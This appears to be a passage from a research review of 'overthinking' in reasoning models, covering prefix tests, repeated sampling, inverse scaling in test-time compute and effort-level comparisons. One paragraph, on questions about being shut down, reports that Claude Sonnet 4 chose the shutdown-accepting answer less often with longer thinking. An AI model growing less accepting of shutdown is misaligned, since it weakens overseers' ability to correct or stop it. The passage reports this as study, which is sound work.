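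Guessing would also inflate the harmful rate. If the tenth guess is the final answer, the model is right earlier and wrong at the end in 0.75 × (1 − 0.75⁹) of cases, or 69 per cent. A model that guessed this way on only 16 per cent of the questions and never changed its answer on the rest would have a harmful rate of 11 per cent, the same as the rate for multiple-choice questions. Real prefixes share most of their text with their neighbours, so their answers are not independent and ten prefixes offer fewer than ten real chances to be right, although Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged 125 steps rather than ten.

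Caldarella and colleagues reply that if random changes of answer explained the result, multiple-choice questions should show at least as much harm as free-form ones, because a random pick is more likely to be right when there are few options. They found less harm on multiple-choice questions.

This is a good argument against blind guessing on free-form questions, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. In either format, a model that has narrowed a problem down to two values, one of them right, can switch between them and reach the right one by chance. The two formats also involve different questions, and longer traces give a model more chances to reach the right answer by luck. In the text-only tests, Qwen3's traces on AIME, which is free-form, had three times as many steps as its traces on GPQA.

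As a robustness check, Caldarella and colleagues repeated the test on MathVision with different random seeds, a reworded stopping sentence and a different answer extractor. The ranking of questions by how early the model first got them right stayed much the same. This offers some further support, since it would be surprising if early correct answers were pure luck. However, the ranking covers every question, including the many that models solved with no reasoning and those they never solved, so it could stay stable even if the early correct answers in most of the harmful cases were luck.

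Song and colleagues had run a similar test in 2025. They forced an answer after each sentence in traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, and chose the best stopping point in hindsight. Average accuracy over mathematics and tool-use tasks rose by 8 per cent. Few errors remained, which they took as confirmation that many of the model's failures came from overthinking rather than inability. The test had the same weakness, though. With an attempt after every sentence, some of the recovered answers were probably ones the model could not have reached reliably.

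### Many answers at each point

Sampling several answers at the same point in a trace separates a lucky right answer from one the model would give consistently. According to *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025), the model in a typical trace cannot produce the right answer at first, then produces it some of the time, and eventually produces it every time. A single forced answer in the middle stage might be right or wrong, and the prefix test would count the first right one as the moment the model solved the problem.

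Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, applied repeated sampling on a large scale. They gave 963 questions to six models and collected 16 traces per question from each model. They divided each trace into steps of about 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers after every step, keeping the reasoning up to that point fixed. Their measures are:

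P(k) = the share of the 16 answers after step k that are correct

L(k) = the number of reasoning tokens up to step k

k* = the earliest step at which P(k) reaches its highest value

overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k*) ÷ L(n)

accuracy degradation = P(k*) − P(n)

Here n is the last step. Suppose a trace has 2,000 tokens, and the number of correct answers peaks at 14 of 16 after 600 tokens, then falls to 12 by the end. The overthinking ratio is 1 − 600 ÷ 2,000, or 70 per cent, and the accuracy degradation is 2/16, or 12.5 percentage points. With only one answer per step, P(k) would be either 0 or 1, and the average accuracy degradation would equal the harmful rate H. Guan and colleagues' measure is therefore a version of the prefix test that gives less weight to isolated correct answers.

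The table gives the average over four groups of questions, then the accuracy lost on three of them. The fourth group is programming problems. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems that are easier than those in AIME. The AIME column combines the exams from 2024 to 2026.

| Model | Redundant length (%) | Points lost, average | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41.1 | 7.68 | 1.66 | 3.02 | 16.15 |
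| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.5 | 9.07 | 1.24 | 2.52 | 14.23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 74.4 | 5.64 | 1.73 | 1.53 | 10.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 66.7 | 13.40 | 2.82 | 9.76 | 25.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 64.8 | 9.50 | 1.80 | 7.52 | 18.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 68.6 | 8.88 | 1.75 | 4.96 | 16.42 |

On average, 64.3 per cent of the reasoning came after the best point, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 points below its peak. More redundancy did not mean a larger loss of accuracy. MATH-500, on which the models' final answers were about 95 per cent correct, had the most redundant reasoning (78.8 per cent) and the smallest loss (1.83 points). This suggests that nearly all overthinking is verbose on problems that a model can solve comfortably. GPQA had less redundancy and by far the largest loss.

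The contrast with the single-answer test is greatest on AIME, where Caldarella and colleagues found a harmful rate of 33.3 per cent for Qwen3, while the two Qwen3 models in Guan and colleagues' study lost 2.5 and 1.5 points. The two studies used different problem sets and perhaps different versions of the model, so luck may not account for the whole gap. But the gap is hard to explain unless many of the early correct answers in the single-answer test were ones the model gave only occasionally. The results also undercut the argument from answer format, since GPQA is multiple-choice and shows far more loss than the two free-form mathematics benchmarks.

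Even with 16 answers per point, chance still affects the measure, because k* is chosen for having the highest score. Suppose a model had exactly a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly at every point in a trace, so that reasoning neither helped nor harmed. With 22 points, about the length of an average GPQA trace, the best point would have nearly 12 of its 16 answers right by chance. The final point would average 8, so the measure would show a loss of more than 20 percentage points even though the model's chance of answering correctly had not changed.

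Guan and colleagues tested the effect of the number of answers by discarding some of them. The average loss was 11.07 points with four answers per step, 9.87 with eight, 9.34 with twelve and 9.03 with all sixteen. The average was still falling at sixteen, so the true loss is lower than 9 points, but it's unclear from these figures how much lower. The inflation is probably worst on GPQA, where a model that is unsure among four options gets some answers right at every point. Choosing the best point with half of the answers and scoring it with the other half would remove this bias.

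### Flips and settled answers

*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) defines a positive flip as a change from a wrong answer to the right one between two consecutive points, and a negative flip as the reverse. The sorting trace above has two positive flips, at steps 1 and 4, and two negative flips, at steps 3 and 5. For a fixed set of questions, the change in accuracy between any two points equals the number of positive flips between them minus the number of negative flips, divided by the number of questions.

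The paper's flip counts don't match its accuracy results. For 60 AIME problems, it reports 24 positive and 79 negative flips after 12,000 tokens. That net loss of 55 correct answers would cut accuracy by more than 90 points, but the accuracy table shows a fall of 0.9 points. The paper's definitions are useful, but its flip counts are unreliable.

How long a flip lasts matters as much as its direction. Suppose a model's forced answers to a multiple-choice question are C, C, A, C, C, and the right answer is A. The prefix test counts this as harmful overthinking, because the model was right after the third prefix and wrong at the end. A more natural reading is that the model favoured C throughout and switched to A only briefly.

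In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that such brief changes are common. They forced an answer after every sentence and counted a transient flip whenever a model left an answer and returned to it within a few sentences. When they accepted a new answer only after it had lasted for several consecutive sentences, Qwen3-4B's average number of changes per trace fell from 3.59 to 0.61 on multiple-choice questions and from 7.15 to 1.64 on mathematics problems with numerical answers. On GPQA's Diamond subset, it fell from 10.9 to 1.5. Most changes of answer were therefore too short-lived to represent a change of conclusion, and a test that stops at the first correct prefix may pick up many of them.

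In the same data, models often settled on an answer early. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32 per cent of queries, and it wrote another 760 tokens after its last change. The results varied widely by task. When the model only had to choose a tool from a list, the answer it gave with no reasoning stayed the same throughout in 97.7 per cent of cases. This was true of only 19.4 per cent of the mathematics problems, so reasoning usually affected the answer on those.

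Datta and colleagues tracked whether the answer changed, not whether it was correct, so an answer that settled early could still be wrong. A model that settles on a wrong answer and explains it at length isn't overthinking in either sense. Their results do suggest that on simple choices the extra reasoning mostly leaves the answer unchanged.

### Continuing again from a right answer

All these measures look back over a finished trace and pick out its best moment. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, a study from November 2026, avoid this by working forwards. They argue that whether to stop depends on two probabilities at the same point in a trace:

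gain from stopping = chance that the answer given now is right − chance that the final answer will be right

Deciding whether to stop a trace early requires both the probability that its current answer is right and the probability that its final answer will be. Two traces may each have a 50 per cent chance of ending with the right answer, while the current answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right in the first and a 25 per cent chance in the second. Stopping now would raise expected accuracy by 25 points in the first trace and lower it by 25 in the second. A monitor that predicted only the final result would treat the two traces as identical.

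To estimate the difference, they gave MATH-500 problems to a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and forced an answer every 512 tokens. In each trace, they took the first checkpoint with a correct answer if it came within the first 2,048 tokens, regardless of whether the final answer was correct. This gave 379 starting points. From each one, they had the model continue four more times, with new random choices.

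The model's answer was correct at all 379 starting points, and the continuations ended with a correct answer 96.4 per cent of the time. Further reasoning therefore lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the starting points, all four continuations kept the right answer. If some of the starting answers were lucky, the real harm is smaller, because the 3.6 points include continuations that lost a lucky answer.

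The losses were concentrated in a few problems. Twelve of the starting points came from traces that had originally ended in a wrong answer. New continuations from those points kept the right answer only 47.9 per cent of the time, compared with 98.0 per cent from the others. When the researchers generated eight new traces for each of 367 problems, ten problems accounted for 40 per cent of the traces that were right early and wrong at the end. This is the best evidence that harmful overthinking is more than noise, since random errors would not keep recurring on the same problems. Even on those problems, the outcome was not fixed, because the model lost the answer only about half the time when it continued from the same correct starting point.

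Overall, 3.4 per cent of the new traces were right early and wrong at the end. The rate stayed between 1.9 and 3.8 per cent across six small models and on OlympiadBench, a harder benchmark on which the 1.5-billion-parameter model's final accuracy was 48.8 per cent, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the prefix test gave much higher rates. The number of forced answers is a likelier reason, at least in part. In one comparison on 240 traces, checking every 256 tokens instead of every 512 raised the number of traces found to have left a right answer from five to seven, and Caldarella and colleagues checked at every line break.

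Zhou, Rong and Lin also explain why a group of long traces can appear to get worse even when no individual trace does. Easy problems tend to finish early with correct answers, so the traces still running late on come mostly from hard problems. The same effect may explain Caldarella and colleagues' finding that the chance of remaining correct falls to about 20 per cent some 100 steps after the first correct prefix. Only very long traces continue for another 100 steps, and a model is most likely to be struggling in those.

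The forward test was limited to models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and to mathematical problems, and most of the runs capped traces at 4,096 tokens. Nobody appears to have run it on GPQA, where the other measures show the most harm, or on a task such as sorting number words, where a familiar wrong answer competes with the right one.

### Models given the correct solution

If a model abandons a correct answer because it had only partly worked it out, giving it a complete solution should help. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) tested this in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, using the AIME 2024 problems and three models: two distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning. They split each trace wherever the model wrote "Wait" or "Alternatively". After each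 section, they inserted the correct reasoning and answer, starting with "Alternatively" so that it looked like the model's own work, and let the model continue.

All three models often wrote a great deal more after seeing the solution, questioned it and sometimes rejected it for a wrong answer, although the researchers had expected them to adopt it and finish. On one problem, none of the models accepted the solution with any confidence. In one trace, the model returned to the correct answer, 315, nearly 3,000 tokens after the solution had appeared, and said only that it "might be correct" given the time available. In only two cases did a model begin to accept the solution consistently once it had done enough reasoning of its own.

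Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues report token counts and individual cases but no overall rejection rate, so their experiment shows that models can reason past a correct solution but not how often they do. Some of the extra reasoning was justified, because the model had no indication that the inserted passage was reliable, and a model that accepted any solution in its trace would accept wrong ones too. The problems were also hard, and a model may not have been able to follow a solution it could not have found.

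Zhou, Rong and Lin ran nearly the opposite experiment. At 90 points where their small model had the right answer, they inserted a false statement that it had made an error and that the correct answer was a different one. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, the model gave the inserted answer 64.4 per cent of the time and the right one 32.2 per cent. When they let it continue reasoning, it ended with the right answer 93.6 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 94.4 per cent without the false statement.

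In both experiments, a single inserted passage often had less influence than the rest of the trace. As a result, the small model often resisted a false claim on problems it could solve, and the other models often failed to use a correct solution on problems they found hard. The false-hint result also shows a weakness in every test that forces an answer partway through, because the answer can depend heavily on the last sentence before the cut, even if the model would have rejected that sentence a moment later. If a trace only mentions the right answer as one possibility, the forced answer may repeat it, and the prefix test will count the problem as already solved.

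## Easy questions with more and less thinking

Researchers can also let the model finish its trace, rather than forcing an answer partway through, and compare runs of the same question in which it thought more or less. This can also detect cases where thinking misled the model from the first sentence, which the prefix test would count as an inability to answer the question. The difficulty is working out why one run was longer than another.

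### Extra thinking that changes little

Early criticism of reasoning models was mostly about waste. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, published by Chen, Xu and colleagues in December 2024, showed that these models wrote far more tokens than ordinary chat models on simple arithmetic but were hardly more accurate. The paper counted everything after the first correct answer as overthinking, even if it did no harm.

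Models that can answer with thinking switched on or off allow a fairer comparison, because both sets of answers come from the same model. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, ran Qwen3 models both ways on questions that a bright middle-school student could solve. On simple questions, the thinking models took five to twenty times as long. The largest of them, Qwen3-235B-A22B, gave these results on word problems in arithmetic and on date calculations:

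| Task | Accuracy, thinking off (%) | Accuracy, thinking on (%) | Words, off | Words, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, grade 1 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 47 | 320 |
| Arithmetic, grade 5 | 76.0 | 90.4 | 127 | 702 |
| GSM8K (harder school problems) | 74.8 | 91.5 | 118 | 1,022 |
| Dates, easiest level | 95.9 | 99.4 | 71 | 261 |
| Dates, hardest level | 8.7 | 45.4 | 324 | 3,336 |

On the grade 1 problems, thinking made the responses seven times as long and added 2.6 points of accuracy. The gain was larger on harder problems. Most of the extra words on the easiest questions were wasted, but thinking didn't lower this model's accuracy at any level of either task.

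Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, built an even easier test called S1-Bench. They kept a question only if small ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered it correctly in all 30 attempts. The 422 remaining questions average about 14 tokens and cover reasoning, common knowledge, simple instructions and analysis of a short text. The small models answered in 42 tokens on average, and the 28 reasoning models used 13.8 times as many. The reasoning traces often began with a remark that the question was easy but still ran long.

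Most of the larger reasoning models still scored above 99 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 and the full DeepSeek-R1 made no mistakes, using 166 and 646 tokens per answer respectively. The lower scores came mainly from small models, such as the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 81.5 per cent. Another small model, s1.1-7B, scored 88.6 per cent, but nearly all its lost marks came from responses without a properly separated final answer.

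S1-Bench can easily exaggerate the harm, because a question was included only if the small ordinary models scored 100 per cent on it, so a reasoning model could only match them or do worse. The Qwen3 models are a better check because they were not used to choose the questions. With thinking off, the 1.7-billion-parameter version answered 95.7 to 98.1 per cent of the questions correctly on all ten attempts, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. With thinking on, it answered 97.4 per cent correctly on all five attempts. Its accuracy was roughly the same with thinking on, but its answers were about five times as long.

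*LLMTHINKBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, July 2025), a study of basic arithmetic, appears to show real harm. It tested 53 models on freshly generated problems of 14 kinds, including adding, sorting and averaging lists of whole numbers. The models included Microsoft's Phi-4 models, which come in ordinary and reasoning versions. In the table, "format" is the share of responses that followed the instructions for presenting the answer.

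| Model | Reasoning model | Accuracy (%) | Format (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | no | 78.9 | 97.5 | 379 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | yes | 72.2 | 96.2 | 6,066 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | yes | 69.5 | 88.9 | 6,781 |
| Phi-4-mini | no | 54.6 | 95.0 | 292 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | yes | 70.2 | 89.6 | 3,172 |

Phi-4-reasoning wrote 16 times as much as Phi-4 and was 6.7 points less accurate. Formatting explains little of that accuracy gap, though it may explain much of the larger one for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. But in the same study, the reasoning version of the smaller Phi-4-mini improved on the original by more than 15 points.

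Srivastava and colleagues also reran the reasoning models with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Accuracy fell to 53.5 per cent for Phi-4-reasoning and 44.3 per cent for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Additional training had already made these models worse than Phi-4 at basic arithmetic, and the limit made them worse still. A shorter limit might have helped if the models had found the right answers early and then changed them, but many responses probably reached the limit before giving an answer. Some of the problems are also harder than "basic arithmetic" suggests, since multiplying a whole list of numbers takes many steps.

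Guan and colleagues' 2026 results fit this pattern of waste, because most of the reasoning they measured came after accuracy peaked.

### The simplest puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. They used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

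On the simplest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest ones. In the traces for simple puzzles, the reasoning models often found the correct solution early and then explored wrong ones.

Lawsen (2025) raised the main objection in a published comment on the paper. A Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take at least 32,767, and Lawsen argued that models failed because they had no room to write so many moves. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them.

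Both criticisms are serious, but they apply to the hard puzzles and don't undermine the low-difficulty result. A tower of three discs takes only seven moves, which fits easily within any limit. The result is still modest, because "as well or better" includes many ties. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 also differ in their training, so comparing them shows the effect of thinking less clearly than comparing the two modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

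### Counting two pieces of fruit

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that more thinking can lower accuracy on an easy question. Inverse scaling means that accuracy falls as a resource increases. Researchers first used the term for tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, but here the resource is the number of reasoning tokens.

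Each question begins with two objects, as in "You have an apple and an orange", and ends by asking how many there are. The answer is always 2. One to five distractors, irrelevant passages that make the question look harder, are placed in between. An invented example in the same style is: "You have an apple and an orange, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the apple is a Bramley. Calculate how many fruits you have."

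Gema and colleagues wrote 2,500 questions with mathematical distractors, such as statements of probability, and another 2,500 with snippets of Python code that suggest other ways of counting. Each set has 500 questions for each number of distractors. Adding distractors makes a prompt longer and more confusing without changing the question.

The researchers varied the amount of thinking in two main ways. In the controlled set-up, they gave each model a thinking budget. For Claude and the open-weight models, the prompt specified a number of tokens, with a phrase such as "think harder" and the instruction "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". They could also turn thinking off for these models. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings and could not turn thinking off. They ran every question three times at each budget and plotted average accuracy against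 the average number of tokens the model actually wrote.

In the natural set-up, the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking and didn't mention a budget. The model answered each question five times. The researchers ranked each question's five responses from shortest to longest, then calculated accuracy at each rank across all questions. Every question contributes one response to each rank, so the longest responses do not come mainly from the hardest questions.

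Gema and colleagues tested nine models and described three in most detail:

| Model | Mathematical distractors, controlled | Mathematical distractors, natural | Code distractors, controlled | Code distractors, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | from nearly 100% to 85–90% | similar fall | from nearly 100% to about 80% | smaller fall |
| DeepSeek R1 | no clear trend | from 70% to 30% with five distractors | little change | little change |
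| OpenAI o3 | stable | slight fall | rises | rises with one distractor, uneven with more |

With little or no thinking, all the models were nearly perfect on the mathematical version. A young child could answer these questions, but Claude Opus 4 got up to 15 per cent of them wrong as its reasoning traces grew longer. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 became less accurate with a single distractor, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 did so only with several.

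DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell much more, but only in the natural set-up. Even its shortest responses to questions with five distractors were right only 70 per cent of the time. The researchers ran a version of R1 compressed to 4 bits per parameter to save memory, so its error rates may differ somewhat from the full model's.

In some tests, models became more accurate with more thinking. On the questions with code, a larger budget improved o3's accuracy at every number of distractors, but o3 started from a low level and still did worse than Claude Opus 4 did after its accuracy had declined. On the mathematical questions in the controlled set-up, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved from no thinking to a short trace, then levelled off. o4-mini also improved when there were several distractors. In the natural set-up, all three got worse on the mathematical questions as their responses got longer.

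o3's stability on the mathematical questions may have a simple explanation. It wrote shorter traces than Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 on that task, so Gema and colleagues may never have observed it at lengths where the other two ran into trouble.

In the readable traces, the model often began with the distractors, considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and gave a wrong answer. This resembles harmful overthinking, though nobody forced the models to answer partway through these traces to count how often it happened. The models also tended to try to use every piece of information in the prompt. This is sensible when a user supplies only relevant facts, but here it led them to put irrelevant numbers into the calculation.

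Irrelevant information doesn't always have this effect. On GSM-IC, a set of school arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high as the models thought for longer. The same was true on three other standard arithmetic benchmarks. After finding no decline on tests like these, they designed the counting questions to discover what would cause one. The error rates on those questions are therefore evidence that the failure can happen, but they don't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

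### Questions that look like famous paradoxes

Gema and colleagues noticed that models seemed to judge a question's difficulty by its wording. To test this, they wrote 812 easy questions that resembled well-known paradoxes. One was based on the birthday paradox, which is that in a group of only 23 people, there is a better-than-even chance that two share a birthday. The researchers tell the model that in a room of n people there is a 50.7 per cent chance that at least two share a birthday, then ask how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Google DeepMind had used a similar question on a recruitment page to catch applicants who relied on a language model.

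Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 both became less accurate with larger thinking budgets. They typically began by stating that the problem resembled a particular paradox, then tried to apply that paradox's complicated solution. Both models also became less accurate as their reasoning got longer in the natural set-up.

This test included 92 questions with no distractors and 180 each with one, three, five and seven. Oddly, adding distractors in the controlled set-up tended to make the models more accurate, especially o3. This helps to explain the errors. Gema and colleagues argue that the extra text hid the resemblance to the paradox, so the models focused more on the actual question.

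That reading is plausible, since it is otherwise hard to see why irrelevant text would help. The evidence for it is weaker for o3 than for the other two models, because OpenAI doesn't show o3's raw traces, so the researchers couldn't check whether it recognised the paradoxes. The result also suggests that the number of reasoning tokens is only part of the problem. A model that misjudges the type of question can go wrong in a short trace too, and a longer trace gives it room to carry out the wrong method in full.

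### Whether the length caused the errors

In the natural set-up, a trace may be long because the model had already gone wrong. A model that gets the answer, 2, immediately has little more to write, while one that starts multiplying probabilities may continue for pages. The long responses would then be less accurate even if their length caused no errors.

This effect could be large. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70 per cent of runs. When it fails, it makes the mistake in its first sentence and then always writes more than it does in a correct run. Researchers then rank five runs by length. The shortest response is wrong only if all five are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 per cent. The longest is right only if all five are right, so its accuracy is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. Cutting the long responses short still wouldn't correct any answers, because the mistakes come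 in the first sentence.

Ranking responses to the same question by length controls for differences between questions but not between runs, so DeepSeek R1's fall in accuracy from 70 to 30 per cent is weak evidence that longer reasoning caused it. The evidence is weaker still because R1 showed no clear decline when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves.

The same study's logic puzzles, which are hard, give another reason for caution. In these "zebra puzzles", a model works out from a list of clues which properties belong to which person or thing, on grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8. In the natural set-up, all nine models were less accurate in their longer responses. In the controlled set-up, the three Claude models and o3-mini became more accurate overall with larger budgets, and the other five showed no clear trend.

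If length itself had caused the errors, larger budgets should have caused them too. Gema and colleagues suggest that a stated budget may make a model explore more carefully, whereas a model without one may wander. The difference could equally arise because unsuccessful attempts take longer, and their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The controlled set-up avoids this problem because the researchers choose the budget before the model starts, so a run's mistakes can't affect the size of its budget. When Claude Opus 4 does worse with a larger budget, either the budget or chance must have caused the difference.

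Length need not be the cause of the decline, however. The prompt requires the model to use all its tokens. A model that has counted two pieces of fruit after 50 tokens and must write thousands more has little left to discuss except the distractors. Phrases such as "think harder" also imply that the question is difficult. Part of the decline may therefore result from the instruction, which a user would rarely give.

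Gema and colleagues ran a third version, called cautioned overthinking. The prompt still stated a budget, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, but told the model that it didn't need to use all of it. The Claude models still did worse on the mathematical questions as they thought for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 also did worse on the questions with code, though Claude Opus 4 declined less than when it had to use the whole budget.

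Those two models did worse on mathematical distractors whether the budget was compulsory, optional or absent. This is good evidence that thinking for longer made them worse at these questions. It doesn't show that each added token did harm, because even an optional budget of 16,384 tokens is a hint that the problem is hard. For DeepSeek R1, the evidence on the mathematical questions supports only an association between long responses and wrong answers. The evidence is stronger on the famous-paradox questions, where R1 also did worse under controlled budgets.

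### Predicting grades and answering questions about shutdown

In another task, closer to everyday work, Gema and colleagues gave the models facts about 500 students, such as study hours, sleep and stress, and asked them to predict each student's grade. Study hours had by far the strongest correlation with the real grades (0.73). With no thinking, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours. With larger thinking budgets, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse.

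The models' first guess was sensible, but with more thinking they replaced it with one that sounded reasonable and fitted the facts less well. Giving them 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades removed the decline for every model except o3-mini. Unlike counting fruit, however, predicting a student's grade has no answer that a person could see at once. Models may make a similar mistake when sorting number words.

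The researchers also ran 15 sets of questions about attitudes that matter for AI safety. Most showed little change with thinking length. The clearest change was in a set about being shut down, where Claude Sonnet 4 chose the answer that accepted shutdown 60 per cent of the time without extended thinking and 47 per cent at the largest budget. o3 moved slightly the other way, from 72 to 76 per cent. In many of its longer responses, Claude Sonnet 4 questioned whether its stated preference was real. Because these questions ask for an attitude, the results show that thinking can change an answer but not that it introduced an error.

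### Effort settings on models from 2026

Several studies from late 2026 compare effort levels on much newer models, but they use difficult tasks. None repeats the questions about counting two pieces of fruit, so they can't show whether the newer models would still get those wrong.

*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on simulated physics experiments. The model sees seven pictures from inside an apparatus and must work out which controls someone operated outside it at each of six steps. An answer counts as correct only if all six steps are right. On the same 200 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59.5 per cent at low effort and 74.0 per cent at high effort, while the score of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 15.5 to 8.0 per cent.

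Gemini fell from 31 correct answers to 16, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. But Lin and colleagues kept the initial limit on output tokens the same at both effort levels and requested a completed answer when necessary. High effort may have used up more of that limit, so running out of tokens could account for some of the drop. Individual experiments had too few questions for their results to be interpreted with confidence. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol's drop from 70 to 50 per cent on one apparatus was a difference of two questions out of ten.

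Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't decline in a second study. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built 125 interactive puzzles that a model solves by clicking and dragging on a web page. The puzzles are hard for models but easy for people, who solved 94.1 per cent of them and took about half a minute on each. Ding and colleagues ran four models from their lowest effort level to their highest, and three improved substantially.

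A third study, *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), looked at Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on longer jobs such as fixing software and handling customer requests. It found a clear gain from low to high effort but no measurable gain from high to maximum effort. The table shows all three studies, but the success rates are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Study | Lower effort (%) | Higher effort (%) |
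|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | CaveBench | 59.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | CaveBench | 15.5 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | TuringSpace | 29.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | TuringSpace | 28.8 | 52.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | TuringSpace | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | TuringSpace | 29.6 to 33.6 at all levels | 29.6 to 33.6 at all levels |
| Kimi-K3 | Zeng and colleagues | 69.7 (low) | 78.4 (high) |

More effort improved results in five of the seven comparisons, made little difference in one and worsened them in one. This is consistent with the counting results, because models have more errors to correct on hard tasks.

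Kimi-K3 used 0.80 million more tokens across the tasks at maximum effort than at high effort, and 81 per cent of those extra tokens went on tasks whose outcome didn't change. When it could solve a task at both levels, it used 1.62 times as many tokens at maximum effort. Zeng and colleagues deleted repetition and padding from the model's reasoning while it worked, which confirmed that much of the reasoning was unnecessary. On one set of software tasks, they removed 41 per cent of the reasoning, and the success rate rose from 89.0 to 89.5 per cent. On a set of tool-use tasks, they removed 46 per cent, and the success rate fell from 65.0 to 62.3 per cent.

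With thinking turned off, however, Kimi-K3 used 1.48 million more tokens than at low effort and did slightly worse. On two of the benchmarks, its visible replies and actions were about twelve times as long as at low effort. Without a reasoning trace, a model may do some of the same work in its visible output.

Comparing different models can mislead us about what thinking does. Across ten models at similar settings in TuringSpace, those that wrote more reasoning tended to solve fewer puzzles. GPT-6 Astra used 319 thinking tokens per attempt and solved 74.1 per cent, while Kimi-K3 used 24,015 and solved 32.0 per cent. But GPT-6 Astra did better when Ding and colleagues raised its effort. The stronger models needed less thinking at a given setting, so the comparison doesn't show that thinking made the others weak.

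Ding and colleagues also studied 293 failed attempts by Kimi-K3 and two Qwen3.8 models. In 68 per cent of them, the mistaken belief that led to failure appeared within the first two steps, when the typical attempt had produced only 18 per cent of its thinking tokens. The models questioned the belief at least once in 89.4 per cent of the failures but abandoned it in only 7.5 per cent. In 58 attempts, the model worked out all or most of the correct solution, but in 36 of those it returned to its original mistake. Those 36 look like harmful overthinking, but most of the others fit the simpler pattern of a long trace that follows an early error.

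### Thinking models against instruct models

Reasoning models can still do worse than ordinary ones. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (August 2026), Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues tested small open-weight models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. They compared "thinking" models, which write a long trace, with "instruct" models, which are trained to follow instructions without one. The thinking models were more accurate on four of the six benchmarks.

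On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, the instruct models answered 58.4 per cent of questions correctly and the thinking models 54.1 per cent, even though the instruct models skipped necessary steps in more of their responses (34.2 per cent against 20.3 per cent). Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that quick recognition of an argument's structure helps on this test. But neither group reached 60 per cent, so LogiQA2 was not an easy test for these models. The thinking and instruct versions had also received different training, so the difference in scores may not come from the length of their traces.

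Nyandwi and colleagues also used another language model to label what happened in each trace. Across the text-only models, traces that expressed doubt were 13.9 percentage points less likely to end correctly than traces that didn't. To separate the effect of doubt from that of difficulty, they had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared traces for the same problem. In the thinking version, the difference almost disappeared, with traces that expressed doubt 0.6 points more likely to end correctly. Traces in which the model corrected itself were 26.7 points more likely to end correctly than other traces for the same problem.

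## Breaking simple instructions after thinking

A response can have the right content and still fail because it breaks a simple instruction about form. If a user asks for a poem about the sea with no commas, a good poem with one comma fails. A requirement like this, which a program can check, is called a constraint. SortBench had a constraint that the output contain only the sorted list, and DeepSeek-r1 lost many of its marks by adding explanations.

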